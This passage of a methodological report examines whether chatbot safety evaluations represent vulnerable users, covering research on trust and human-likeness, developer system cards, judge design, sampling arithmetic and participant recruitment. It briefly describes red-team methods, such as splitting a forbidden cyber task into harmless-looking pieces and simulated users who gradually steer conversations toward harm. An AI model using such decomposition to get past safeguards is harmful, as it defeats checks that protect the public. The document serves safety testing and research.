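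| Kadambi and colleagues | Competence | No significant change | Rose a lot |

The effects in the last study are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use. Each of the 58 people in that part of the study used nine versions of the chatbot in a row, which made the differences easy to notice, and the least competent version was deliberately bad. But the contrast between warmth and competence fits Study 2, where human-like changes affected neither perceived competence nor trust.

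Some evidence suggests that human-like cues do raise trust. Klein's (2025) meta-analysis of experiments on text chatbots, *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, found a small positive effect on a range of responses that included trust, attitudes and rapport, according to *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026). A small average effect is compatible with most of the results in the table, since individual studies would often fail to detect it.

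### Which kind of mind people trust

Attributing a mind to AI may affect trust differently depending on whether people see agency or experience in it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. Participants then saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they switched 58 per cent of the time. Switching didn't improve their accuracy, because the other answers actually came from earlier participants and were right about as often as their own.

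Participants also rated ChatGPT on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. People who rated it higher on intelligence took its advice more often, while those who rated it higher on experience took its advice slightly less often.

The link with intelligence is not surprising, because "knowing" and "memory" were among the ten capacities, and people who think ChatGPT knows a lot are likely to follow its advice on geography. The link with experience is weak, and few people can have had high scores for experience, since the average rating was only 12 out of 100. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people follow a chatbot's advice because they think it has feelings.

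In the same study, people who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were, if anything, less likely to take its advice (a correlation of −0.10). An evaluator who relied only on the questionnaire would have identified the wrong people as being at risk of following bad advice.

### Why the ratings go together anyway

People who find a chatbot more human-like tend to say they trust it more, even in experiments where human-like cues didn't affect trust. In Reani and colleagues' study, perceived human-likeness correlated with cognitive trust at 0.39 and with affective trust at 0.59. Cohn and colleagues also found a strong link.

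Some of this correlation could come from how people use rating scales, since a person who gives high numbers to everything will score high on both human-likeness and trust. A general liking for AI would have the same effect. People who already trust a chatbot may also come to see it as more human. Reani and colleagues conclude that human-likeness lowers people's sense of risk by raising trust, but they rely on these correlations for that conclusion, not on the random assignment.

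Their experiment doesn't prove the opposite either. Participants rated the fully human-like adviser only about a third of a standard deviation more human-like than the fully mechanical one. If the correlation of 0.39 were entirely causal, that difference would have raised cognitive trust by about 0.14 standard deviations, which a comparison between two groups of about 157 people would usually miss.

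### Topic, stakes, voice and time

The effect of human-likeness on trust seems to depend on the topic, but with no simple pattern. In the first voice study, Cohn and colleagues also varied whether answers began "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". With "I", people rated answers about medication as more accurate and answers about careers as less accurate. Kadambi and colleagues say that personal topics such as relationships amplified the effects of warmth and empathy, but none of their direct comparisons between topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None of these studies tested whether people who see feelings in a chatbot are more likely to follow its advice about a divorce, where such a link would be most plausible.

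High stakes might make people more careful, or more eager for reassurance. Study 2 used casual topics such as food, and its researchers warn that the results may not apply to medical or financial advice. The financial experiment found no effect of human-like cues on trust, but participants weren't investing their own savings, so it can't show how people act when they have a lot to lose. By contrast, *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* cites experiments in which empathic replies from medical chatbots increased trust.

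Voice could explain why Cohn and colleagues found an effect on perceived accuracy when Study 2 found none on trust. But they also used a different measure and asked about accuracy immediately after each answer. An experiment that used the trust game with both text and voice could separate the two explanations.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that all these experiments took place in a single session, but many people use the same chatbot for years. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* cites research suggesting that a friend-like chatbot wins emotional trust early, while one that acts like a servant earns behavioural trust more slowly by being reliably useful. A five-minute experiment can't reproduce either process. The London patient's trust in AI, for example, came from years of reliable use.

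### What to measure instead

A team that tests reliance with answers that are sometimes wrong should record separately how often people follow the right answers and how often they follow the wrong ones. If a change increases both, people may just trust the product more, but a change that only makes people follow wrong answers more often is clearly bad. A human-likeness score can't replace these measurements, because a dry, competent chatbot with a robot icon may score low on human-likeness and still persuade people to follow its mistakes.

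For the same reason, removing the name, emojis and small talk is unlikely to reduce over-reliance much, though it may help with other problems. The human-like versions in Study 2 led people to chat more without raising trust, and a companion app that keeps a user up until three in the morning can harm her even if she never takes its advice.

If the product will launch in several countries, the team should report the effect and its margin of error for each country, and treat "no significant difference" in a small national sample as inconclusive. It should also decide beforehand how large an increase in reliance on wrong answers would be unacceptable. An increase of 0.20 standard deviations may not matter much in a chat about food, but it could matter a great deal in advice about insulin doses.

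## Which user do current safety evaluations assume?

A team can usually tell which user a safety evaluation assumes from its prompts, its conversation partner and the information given to its judge. OpenAI and Anthropic already test how their models respond to people in crisis, and OpenAI has separate tests for users under 18. The criticism that evaluations assume an unrepresentative user is much stronger for everyday advice and companionship, where the same reply can suit most people and harm a few.

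### The user in the prompt

The simplest safety tests send a model one message and score the reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on how it tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, includes tests of this kind. The tests used harmful requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Without any product-specific instructions, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67 per cent of them. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

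Anthropic combines the seven languages into that one figure, although it says the quality of the model's output varies by language. If each language had the same number of prompts and six of them scored 96.5 per cent, the seventh would have scored about 84 per cent. The real gap may be far smaller, but a company that wants to launch a product in Hindi can't tell how large it is from the combined figure.

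The results also depend on which product the user is using. With the instructions from Anthropic's own consumer app, the harmless rate rose to 99.53 per cent. In longer conversations about child safety, the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout rose from 84 to 100 per cent. People who use the same model through another company's companion app get that company's instructions instead, so these rates may not apply to them.

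Other prompts vary what the user is going through. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes three groups of single messages about suicide and self-harm. Some come from people clearly at risk, such as a user in crisis who asks about methods. Some are harmless, such as questions about prevention research. The rest are ambiguous, and include fiction and indirect expressions of distress. The ambiguous messages are especially valuable because many people in distress don't say so.

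The main benchmark in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of conversations that resemble difficult cases from ChatGPT and other products, chosen because OpenAI's existing models weren't yet responding ideally. The assumed user is therefore someone earlier models served badly, which is a sensible choice for finding failures. But somebody has to recognize a failure before it can get into the benchmark, so if a user slowly stops seeing friends while every reply looks kind, the benchmark probably won't include conversations like hers.

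OpenAI's tests for under-18s cover six topics, including emotional reliance, eating disorders and self-harm. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all six. But OpenAI ran these tests with the protections it applies when its system identifies a user as under 18, so they don't measure how the model responds to a teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult.

OpenAI researchers have also varied the user's identity directly. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examined whether ChatGPT's responses differed according to the user's name, which can suggest a gender or race. The researchers used a second language model to identify differences and had people independently check its results. A team could use a similar design for other facts a chatbot stores about its users. For example, it could send the same request from two accounts, one with a stored memory that the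 user lives alone and the other with a stored memory that she lives with her family.

### The user as conversation partner

In Anthropic's longer tests, policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user. The simulated user generally tries to steer the conversation gradually towards something harmful. The tests on influence operations, for instance, cover 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, in which users reveal their deceptive intentions bit by bit.

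Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Similar lapses could hurt somebody with no bad intentions, like the London patient. However, a test in which the user tries to get something forbidden may not show how a model treats a sincere person who is slowly becoming unwell.

OpenAI tests for this more directly. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI also introduced tests for mental health and emotional reliance. It defines the emotional reliance test as a check for content that breaks its policies on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT.

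By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was using simulated users, which it describes as realistic but adversarial, to test its models in extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated users respond to what the model says, so the conversations can go wrong in ways the testers didn't script. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. These numbers can differ greatly for the same model. If 99 per cent of a model's messages are acceptable and failures occur independently, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.99^50). Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the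 chance lower. But a rate per message still doesn't show how often a heavy user will meet a bad reply, and clinicians worry most about heavy users.

Some tests use a human tester, who may represent an even narrower range of users than a simulation does. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) audited five popular companion apps, including Replika and Nomi. A single researcher followed a script in every app, creating an account and a character, sending a few messages, trying the features, buying and cancelling a subscription, then returning after 4 and 25 hours to see how the app tried to win the user back. Other researchers annotated recordings of the sessions and found 87 cases in which an app misled the user or hid information.

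Using the same script with every app was a good choice because it kept differences between users from causing differences between the apps' results. But it also meant that the audit covered only a newcomer who has little to say. Someone who has confided in a character for six months might get very different messages when she tries to leave. Rauh and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by searching 13,984 app store reviews for the same problems, although people who write reviews are also an unusual group.

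Safety tests often use new accounts, which is a limitation because many chatbots now remember earlier conversations. OpenAI is a partial exception, since it also tested difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with a safeguard that gathers warning signs from a user's other conversations. Such a test can show whether the system makes good use of the information it already has about a user.

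### A judge who knows who is asking

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much knowing about the user changes a judge's safety scores. They used language models to turn Reddit posts into general questions about health and money, then selected 48 questions, none of which contained personal details. One was how to decide between paying off debt and investing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models at the time, answered the questions.

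To create the users, the researchers used Prolific, an online panel, to recruit Americans with postgraduate degrees who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advice. For each of eight themes, including debt, weight and substance use, these professionals invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. They described each client and the risks that unsafe advice would pose, then filled in 14 facts, such as age, income, savings, health, social network and technical literacy. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that compounded each other. The researchers kept three profiles per level for each theme, 72 in total.

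The judge was o3, another OpenAI model. It gave each answer an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and how good the answer's safeguards were. It scored the same answers both without a profile (context-blind) and with one (context-aware).

The answers scored about 5, or "safe", without a profile and 5 to 6 with a low-vulnerability profile. With a medium-vulnerability profile, financial advice scored about the same as it did without a profile, but health advice fell to 4. With a high-vulnerability profile, the score fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for all three models and both subjects.

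The same answer could deserve different scores for different users. A chatbot might recommend building an emergency fund and putting any spare money towards the most expensive debt. This advice would suit the person in one of the study's profiles, who earns $185,000 a year and has $85,000 in savings. But another user might have taken out a second payday loan to repay the first. She would have no spare money, and an answer that doesn't mention debt counselling could leave her looking for a third loan.

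But the size of the fall is doubtful, because the researchers partly built it into the judge's instructions. The context-aware version adds that highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower than framework suggests" and that users with low vulnerability may score 1 point higher, although the researchers describe both sets of instructions as following the same scoring logic. This rule could account for up to half of the fall from 5 to 3. It could also explain the higher scores for the least vulnerable users.

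The rest of the scoring guide already accounts for vulnerability. The judge was supposed to give lower marks to safeguards that ignored the user's particular constraints, which is reasonable because generic advice is worse for someone with unusual problems. Subtracting another point for the same vulnerability seems to count it twice.

Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the judge against human experts, and that the exact scores depend on the judge's instructions. They are somewhat reassured by finding the same pattern for three models and two subjects. But the same judge followed the same instructions in all six cases, so a bias in either would also have produced a consistent pattern.

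The direction of the result is still believable, because a chatbot that knows nothing about a user has to give advice that suits people in general, and this will tend to suit people with several serious problems less well. The code and data are public, so another team could remove the two extra rules, run the judge again and have clinicians and financial advisers score a sample of the answers. Until someone does, the fall from 5 to 3 is better treated as evidence of a problem than as a measure of its size. It also can't show how many real users are at risk, because the 72 profiles aren't a representative sample of any population.

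The study tested health and financial advice, not mind attribution. None of the 14 facts concerns how the user sees the chatbot or how long they have been talking to it. The closest question is about coping with isolation and anxiety. But the method would be fairly simple to extend to mind attribution. A profile could describe a user who has named the chatbot and regards it as the only one who understands him, like the 19-year-old patient who called his chatbot Noah. A judge with that profile might well flag "You can tell me anything", which a context-blind judge would probably pass.

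### Why more context in the prompt didn't close the gap

Real users say something about themselves, which the first experiment did not account for. Kempermann and colleagues therefore ran a second one, adding one, three or five facts from each profile to the question and collecting new answers. They chose the facts in two ways. Ten professionals per theme ranked the 14 facts by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models per theme ranked them by how likely they were to mention them.

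Adding facts raised the scores for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the context-blind scores. Whether the facts came from the professionals' ranking or the users' made no significant difference.

The two rankings were similar. Their top fives shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance, while two lists of five drawn at random from 14 facts would share about 1.8. So people expecting to leave out the facts professionals considered most important doesn't explain why the gap remained.

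Part of the gap probably remained because even the fullest prompt gave the chatbot only five facts, while the judge saw all 14. If a user mentions her income, debts and savings but not that she has trouble reading, the chatbot can produce a careful three-page plan that she can't use. A model may also be given relevant information and fail to use it.

But the instructions could also explain the remaining gap. The gap is one point, which is the difference the extra rule for highly vulnerable users allows, and that rule still applies when the answer is better. The researchers say they scored the new answers the same way as before. If they reused the instructions unchanged, they also told the judge that the chatbot didn't know the user's background, which was no longer entirely true. The experiment therefore can't establish that a well-informed chatbot would still give unsafe advice.

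The second experiment also assumes a typical user, because the researchers combined everyone's answers into one ranking per theme and applied it to clients at all three levels of vulnerability. Someone with a gambling problem may be much less willing to mention debts than someone with a mortgage and a good salary. The rankings also record what people said they would disclose, and people often behave differently when they want help. Real conversations would be better evidence, because users usually reveal things over several messages instead of listing them at the start.

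An evaluation of advice still needs richer prompts to test whether the chatbot adapts to what it has been told. It also needs a context-aware judge to test whether the advice suits the person who receives it. If a chatbot fails because it didn't know something important, having it ask a question before answering may fix the problem.

### Who the human raters are

If people replace the model as judge, evaluators have to choose which people. Google researchers and colleagues created the DICES dataset in 2023 to study this. They had many people of different ages, genders and ethnic groups rate the safety of each chatbot conversation, and kept the individual ratings so that others could look for disagreements between groups.

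A majority vote can hide such disagreements even when the raters represent the population perfectly. Suppose three in ten raters are over 60, and 70 per cent of them consider a reply unsafe, but only 20 per cent of the younger raters do. Overall, 35 per cent of raters will call the reply unsafe, so the majority will pass it. Recruiting more older raters would help only if the team also reported their ratings separately.

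The raters may not represent the population either. Enock and Margetts recruited their UK sample through Prolific, and it overrepresented chatbot users. Some 59 per cent of respondents had a university degree, 89 per cent rated their own digital skills as good or very good, and one in five had used an AI companion at least once. A team that recruits raters from a panel like this could match the census on age and still have very few people who struggle with technology.

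Members of a group may not be the best judges of what harms it. A lonely rater might give top marks to a chatbot that begs her to stay, because it makes her feel wanted. Her rating is good evidence of how the reply comes across to someone like her, but a clinician's assessment or a follow-up study may be better evidence of whether it helps her. Raters' reactions and experts' assessments of harm are worth recording separately, because an average score would hide the replies that users love but experts worry about.

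### Which tests vary the user

| Test | What varies about the user | How the results are reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: single harmful requests | Language | One overall rate for seven languages |
| Anthropic: longer conversations | Persona, aims and tactics | By area of risk |
| Anthropic: messages about self-harm | How clear the risk is | Separately for clear risk |
| OpenAI: under-18 tests | Age, as under 18 or not | Separately for under-18s, by topic |
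| OpenAI: simulated users in distress | Mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm | By topic |
| *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* | Name, as a proxy for gender or race | As differences linked to names |
| Kempermann and colleagues | Vulnerability, at three levels | By level |
| Rauh and colleagues | Nothing, since one researcher follows a script | By type of problem |

The developers' tests mostly vary what a user is asking for or going through, which is often more useful than varying demographics. A chatbot should recognize a suicidal message whether the sender is 25 or 65. But results sorted by topic don't show whether a model handles the same topic worse for some people. A score for emotional reliance could combine excellent responses to a talkative student with poor responses to a widower who writes very short messages.

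None of these tests, as described, varies how much the user knows about AI or how much of a mind they attribute to the chatbot. Only Kempermann and colleagues list the user's social network among the characteristics they vary. Some of the developers' simulated users may well be lonely or convinced that the model is sentient, but readers can't separate those users' results from the rest.

### Where the charge holds

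Differences among customers are mostly irrelevant to tests of weapons and cyber capability. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The user in that judgment is a potential attacker, so recruiting a representative sample of customers would not have made it more accurate. The user also matters less when a model needs less guidance. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its highest category for cyber capability because, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

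Tests of safeguards against misuse also deliberately cover more than the average user. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, and the company spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. In ten of the sessions it reported as possible failures, its testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked harmless. Hardly any customers behave like this, but one successful attacker can do a lot of damage.

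The same reasoning supports using hard cases in mental health tests. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of emotional dependence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only one or two of them, far too few for a useful test. OpenAI and Anthropic instead concentrate on difficult conversations, which is a much better way to find out how a model fails, so it would be unfair to say that either company tests only on healthy, typical adults.

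However, a user who attacks a model is a poor substitute for a user the model might harm. An attacker tries to disguise a request for a forbidden answer, while a vulnerable person may sincerely ask for something allowed, such as a goodnight message or reassurance that her family doesn't understand her. A model could therefore become very good at resisting attackers without getting any better at noticing that she has asked for the same reassurance every night for a month.

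The criticism therefore applies most strongly to tests of everyday advice in which the judge knows nothing about the recipient, and to tests of companionship in which the user is new and has no history. It also applies to human ratings collected from an online panel and reduced to a single average. In all of these, the harm depends on who receives the reply, but the score would be the same whether or not the model served vulnerable people badly. The criticism is narrower for tests of self-harm, delusions and emotional reliance, because developers do include vulnerable users in them, though the published scores generally don't show which of those users the model still fails.

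A team can check an existing evaluation in an afternoon by picking 20 prompts at random, writing down who could plausibly have sent each one, and listing every fact about the user that the judge's instructions provide. If nearly all the prompts could have come from the team's own colleagues and the instructions provide no facts about the user, the evaluation may still be a good test of the model's general politeness, but it provides very little evidence about the customers most likely to be hurt.

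## Recruiting people who differ

A team whose evaluation covers only people like its own colleagues needs a more varied sample. Recruiting more people at random is an expensive way to get one, because a random sample can miss a small group. Even if the sample includes the group, averaging everyone's results can hide how that group differs.

### Why random samples miss rare users

If a share *p* of users has some condition, the chance that a randomly chosen user doesn't have it is 1 − *p*. The chance that nobody in a random sample of *n* users has it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, because all *n* users have to be people without it.

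OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania gives a realistic value for *p*. For a sample of 1,000:

(1 − 0.0007)^1000 = 0.9993^1000 ≈ 0.50

So about half of all such samples would contain nobody in this state. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person, the chance of including none has to be 5 per cent:

0.9993^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9993 ≈ 4,300

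Even then, the sample would contain only three such people on average. The team would have to recruit about 71,000 people to expect 50.

More common groups also become small once researchers divide a sample. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 2,028 adults who matched the UK census, a large sample for a study of that length. About 4 per cent (81 people) used AI every day for companionship or emotional support. The experiment compared five versions of a model, from cold to very friendly, so each version had only about 16 of these daily users.

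### How an average hides harm

Suppose a company replaces its chatbot with a new version that is safer for 98 per cent of its 100,000 users and much more dangerous for the rest.

| Group | Users | Harmed by old version | Harmed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 98,000 | 980 (1%) | 588 (0.6%) |
| Vulnerable users | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 400 (20%) |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 988 (0.99%) |

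The overall rate falls slightly, although vulnerable users are now 20 times as likely to be harmed. A team that looked only at the bottom row would see a small improvement even if it had data on every user. The team has to measure the groups separately, which requires enough vulnerable users in the sample. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 20, of whom the new version would harm about four.

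### The cost of comparing groups

It takes far more people to show that a product affects two groups differently than to show that it has an effect at all. Suppose a team randomly gives half of *N* people a new version and compares the two halves on a loneliness scale with a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 2σ/√*N*. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. For an effect of 0.2σ:

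0.2σ = 2.8 × 2σ/√*N*, so *N* = (5.6 / 0.2)² = 784

Now suppose half of the sample is lonely, and the team wants to know whether the effect is 0.2σ larger for lonely people. Each group has only half of the sample, so the standard error of each group's estimated effect is √2 times as large as before. Taking the difference between the two estimates multiplies the standard error by √2 again. It is now 4σ/√*N*, twice the original, so the team needs four times as many people, or 3,136.

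This assumes groups of equal size. The team needs about 8,700 people if only 10 per cent of the sample is lonely, and about 40,000 if only 2 per cent is. Each of these numbers quadruples if the difference between the groups is 0.1σ instead of 0.2σ.

By the same arithmetic, Guingrich and Graziano would have needed about ten times as many Replika users for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between more and less vulnerable users.

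These are also the numbers of people who have to finish the study, so a team has to recruit more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At that retention rate, a team would have to recruit about 8,500 people for 3,136 to finish. At the 89 per cent completion rate that Kirk and colleagues achieved over four weeks, it would have to recruit about 3,500.

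### Oversampling and reweighting

The usual remedy is oversampling, which means recruiting more people from a small group than its share of users would justify. Suppose the company in the example above tests its new version on 500 vulnerable users and 500 others. It would find about 100 people harmed in the first group and three in the second, so the harm to vulnerable users would be easy to see.

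But the raw total of 103 in 1,000 would wildly overstate the harm among all users. To correct this, the team weights each group by its real share:

(0.98 × 0.6%) + (0.02 × 20%) = 0.99%

Weighting makes the overall average less precise. If an outcome varies about equally within both groups, the weighted average from these 1,000 people is about as precise as an average from a random sample of 520. The lost precision is usually worth accepting for a safety team, which would otherwise know almost nothing about the vulnerable users.

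Weighting also requires knowing how large the group is. If vulnerable users make up 4 per cent of users instead of 2, the new version's overall rate is 1.38 per cent, which is worse than the old version's 1 per cent. The two versions have equal rates when the group is about 2.1 per cent of users. Few companies know the size of such a group that precisely, so the team should report the group's 20 per cent rate separately and treat the weighted average as a rough estimate.

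Oversampling also has to produce groups large enough to compare. Guingrich and Graziano set a quota of 10 per cent for people who were non-binary or of another gender, to allow comparisons between gender groups. About 9 per cent of their 183 participants were non-binary, or roughly 16 people, eight in each condition. Eight people per condition are enough to detect only a very large effect.

### Screening on traits instead of diagnoses

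A team can find people to oversample by giving volunteers a short questionnaire about symptoms or traits. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a trial of Sona, a wellness chatbot, that used this approach. In the first phase, 13 per cent of 624 participants reported some thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The second phase admitted only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the share rose to 20.5 per cent of 650. At these rates, a team that wanted 100 people with such thoughts would need about 770 recruits without the symptom requirement and 490 with it.

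Symptom questionnaires also find people who have problems but no diagnosis. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study of role-play companions, excluded anyone with a serious current mental health condition or in psychiatric treatment. It then sorted the remaining 102 people into four groups by depression, loneliness and social anxiety. The healthiest group had 57 people, and the others had 12, 10 and 23. So participants can still differ a lot in vulnerability after such exclusions, although groups of 10 or 12 are too small to support firm conclusions.

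If a trait is measured as a score, analysing the whole range is better than splitting people into "high" and "low" groups. A split at the median loses about a third of the information in the sample when scores are roughly normally distributed.

Screening works poorly for very rare conditions. If 70 people in a population of 100,000 have a condition, a questionnaire that correctly flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else will flag 63 people who have the condition and about 5,000 who don't. Only about one in 80 of the people flagged has the condition, so researchers would have to interview thousands of people to find the 63.

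### Working with clinics

People with rare or severe conditions are more practical to recruit where they already receive care. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) collected data on chatbot use from consecutive patients at a German university hospital's outpatient clinic over six months. Taking patients in the order they arrive prevents clinicians from picking those with the most striking stories about chatbots.

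A clinic can confirm diagnoses and respond if a participant gets worse, which an online panel can't. The main drawback is that clinic patients have sought and received help, so the sample would miss a man who stopped seeing his doctor because a chatbot told him to. Researchers therefore can't simply reweight a clinic's results to represent everyone with the same condition. Negotiating access can also take longer than a product team has.

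### Donated chat logs

Researchers can also ask people for conversations they have already had, which exposes nobody to a new risk. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* describes how Character.AI users did this. Participants exported their chats with a browser extension, removed anything they didn't want to share, and uploaded the rest at the end of a survey. The donated chats still included very private material, such as suicidal thoughts and accounts of abuse.

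The 237 people who donated weren't typical of those who took the survey. Single people had about 49 per cent higher odds of donating than others, with other characteristics held constant. People who disclosed more to chatbots were also more likely to donate, and people with higher well-being were less likely to. Heavy users were more likely to donate according to the supplement's text but less likely according to its table of results. This uncertainty is important for a study of how heavy use affects people.

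The researchers adjusted for these differences with a Heckman correction, and *Living with AI Companions* used the same method to allow for people who didn't return. The method models who takes part, then uses that model to correct the main analysis for unmeasured factors that affect both participation and the outcome. It works best when something influences whether people donate but has no direct effect on the outcome, such as a technical fault that randomly stopped some people from uploading.

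The model of who donated used length of chatbot use, gender, age and relationship status, the last of which could easily affect well-being directly. It left out well-being and self-disclosure, although both had predicted donation. The correction is probably better than nothing, but it can't make the volunteers a random sample. Donated logs are best for finding out what can go wrong and for writing realistic test conversations, and much worse for estimating how often something goes wrong.

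### Who trials leave out

Researchers who test mental health chatbots often exclude the people most at risk. As a safeguard, *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) screened out people with suicidal thoughts or severe problems that they had great difficulty coping with. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) reports on a pilot that required symptoms of depression or anxiety but excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addiction or active suicidality. *Anna vs. Judith*, a comparison of two AI therapies for social anxiety, excluded people with severe depression or a recent suicide attempt. It also limited participants to 75 messages a day, so it can't show the effects of heavier use.

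Exclusions are common outside mental health too. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot that helps patients prepare for medical appointments. The researchers excluded people with known mental health disorders, sexually transmitted infections or pregnancy. A language model then flagged conversations that suggested one of these conditions, clinicians checked them, and the researchers removed 53, leaving 866. Clinicians rated the chatbot's safety highly, but their ratings don't cover patients with depression, who also need medical appointments.

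Rules about completing a study can exclude people less visibly. Fang and colleagues accepted any fluent English speaker over 18 for their ChatGPT trial, but later excluded people for reasons that included missing the daily task three days in a row. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished. Someone in a depressive episode could easily miss three days, so a team should compare the starting scores of people who finish and people who don't.

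Reviews can make the gap harder to see. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a meta-analysis, excluded children under 14, people at risk of suicide and people with psychotic disorders, so it would not have counted results for these groups even if a good trial had included them.

### Including vulnerable people safely

Excluding vulnerable people from a study protects them. Researchers shouldn't pay someone in acute psychosis to spend a month with a chatbot that might agree with his delusions, and he may be unable to consent. But if the company then releases the chatbot to everyone, people like him will use it with nobody monitoring them.

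The Sona trial shows that researchers can include people with suicidal thoughts, but that protecting them is hard. When a participant's answers raised concern, a clinician tried to contact them, on average within about 11 minutes. In the second phase, a language model also checked conversations for signs of risk. But clinicians reached only 31 per cent of the people flagged in the first phase and 42 per cent in the second.

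In the most serious case, clinicians first tried to reach a participant and failed. A month later the participant triggered another alert, replied by text message and described concrete plans for suicide. A clinician contacted a local crisis service, which arranged for police to check on the participant in person. The procedure eventually worked, but it would be wrong to call the trial safe for the people nobody reached. Some of the trial's authors also have ties to a digital therapeutics company, so an independent trial would be valuable.

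A smaller problem was that some participants were surprised when a clinician called, even though the app had warned them. One suggested putting the warning on its own page at sign-up, which would be easy to do.

Monitoring can be less demanding when participants are at lower risk. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8 per cent of participants triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required contacting the participant.

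Researchers have also included teenagers. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports on surveys of a chatbot's users aged 13 and over. Those aged 13 to 15 had to confirm online that a parent had agreed, while older teenagers could consent for themselves. This is weak proof that a parent knows, but the ethics committee accepted it because the surveys were anonymous and low-risk. An experiment that assigned 13-year-olds to a companion app would need much stronger protection.

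Researchers can also recruit people with diagnosed health problems. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* reviewed 31 studies of adolescents and young adults, eight of which included participants with a diagnosed mental or physical health problem. However, most of the 31 studies had fewer than 200 participants, too few for most comparisons between groups.

The ethical objection is weakest when a study adds no exposure. A team can recruit people who already use its chatbot and randomly give half of them a version with extra safeguards, so nobody gets a riskier product than before. It can also ask patients who have recovered from psychosis for their old chats. Simulated users can catch the most obvious failures before any vulnerable person takes part.

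### Choosing the groups

Demographic groups are the easiest to recruit and reweight, because a census or a company's own records show how large they are. But age only weakly predicts how human a chatbot seems to someone, and it matters more for consent and for how much a person has to lose.

Some traits are more informative than others. People's wish for company predicted how much of a mind they saw in Replika, but their loneliness did not. In exploratory analyses, Fang and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier after four weeks of using ChatGPT, controlling for their initial loneliness.

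A person's situation includes how they already use chatbots, whether they have anyone to confide in, and whether they have slept. Grouping people by situation fits the reported harms better than grouping them by age or gender, though the evidence is mostly correlational. Fang and colleagues found that people who had used companion chatbots before became more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have used AI for companionship or support, though heavy users are probably more likely to have used it for almost anything.

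Which groups to recruit also depends on the harm being studied. In Deng and colleagues' study, automated checks and human reviewers flagged about 24 per cent of the healthiest group's exchanges, mostly for violence or harassment, compared with 6 to 11 per cent in the other groups. But the group whose depression scores rose again after they stopped using the companions was one of the more distressed ones. A team concerned about depression would have studied the wrong people if it had oversampled those with the most flagged exchanges.

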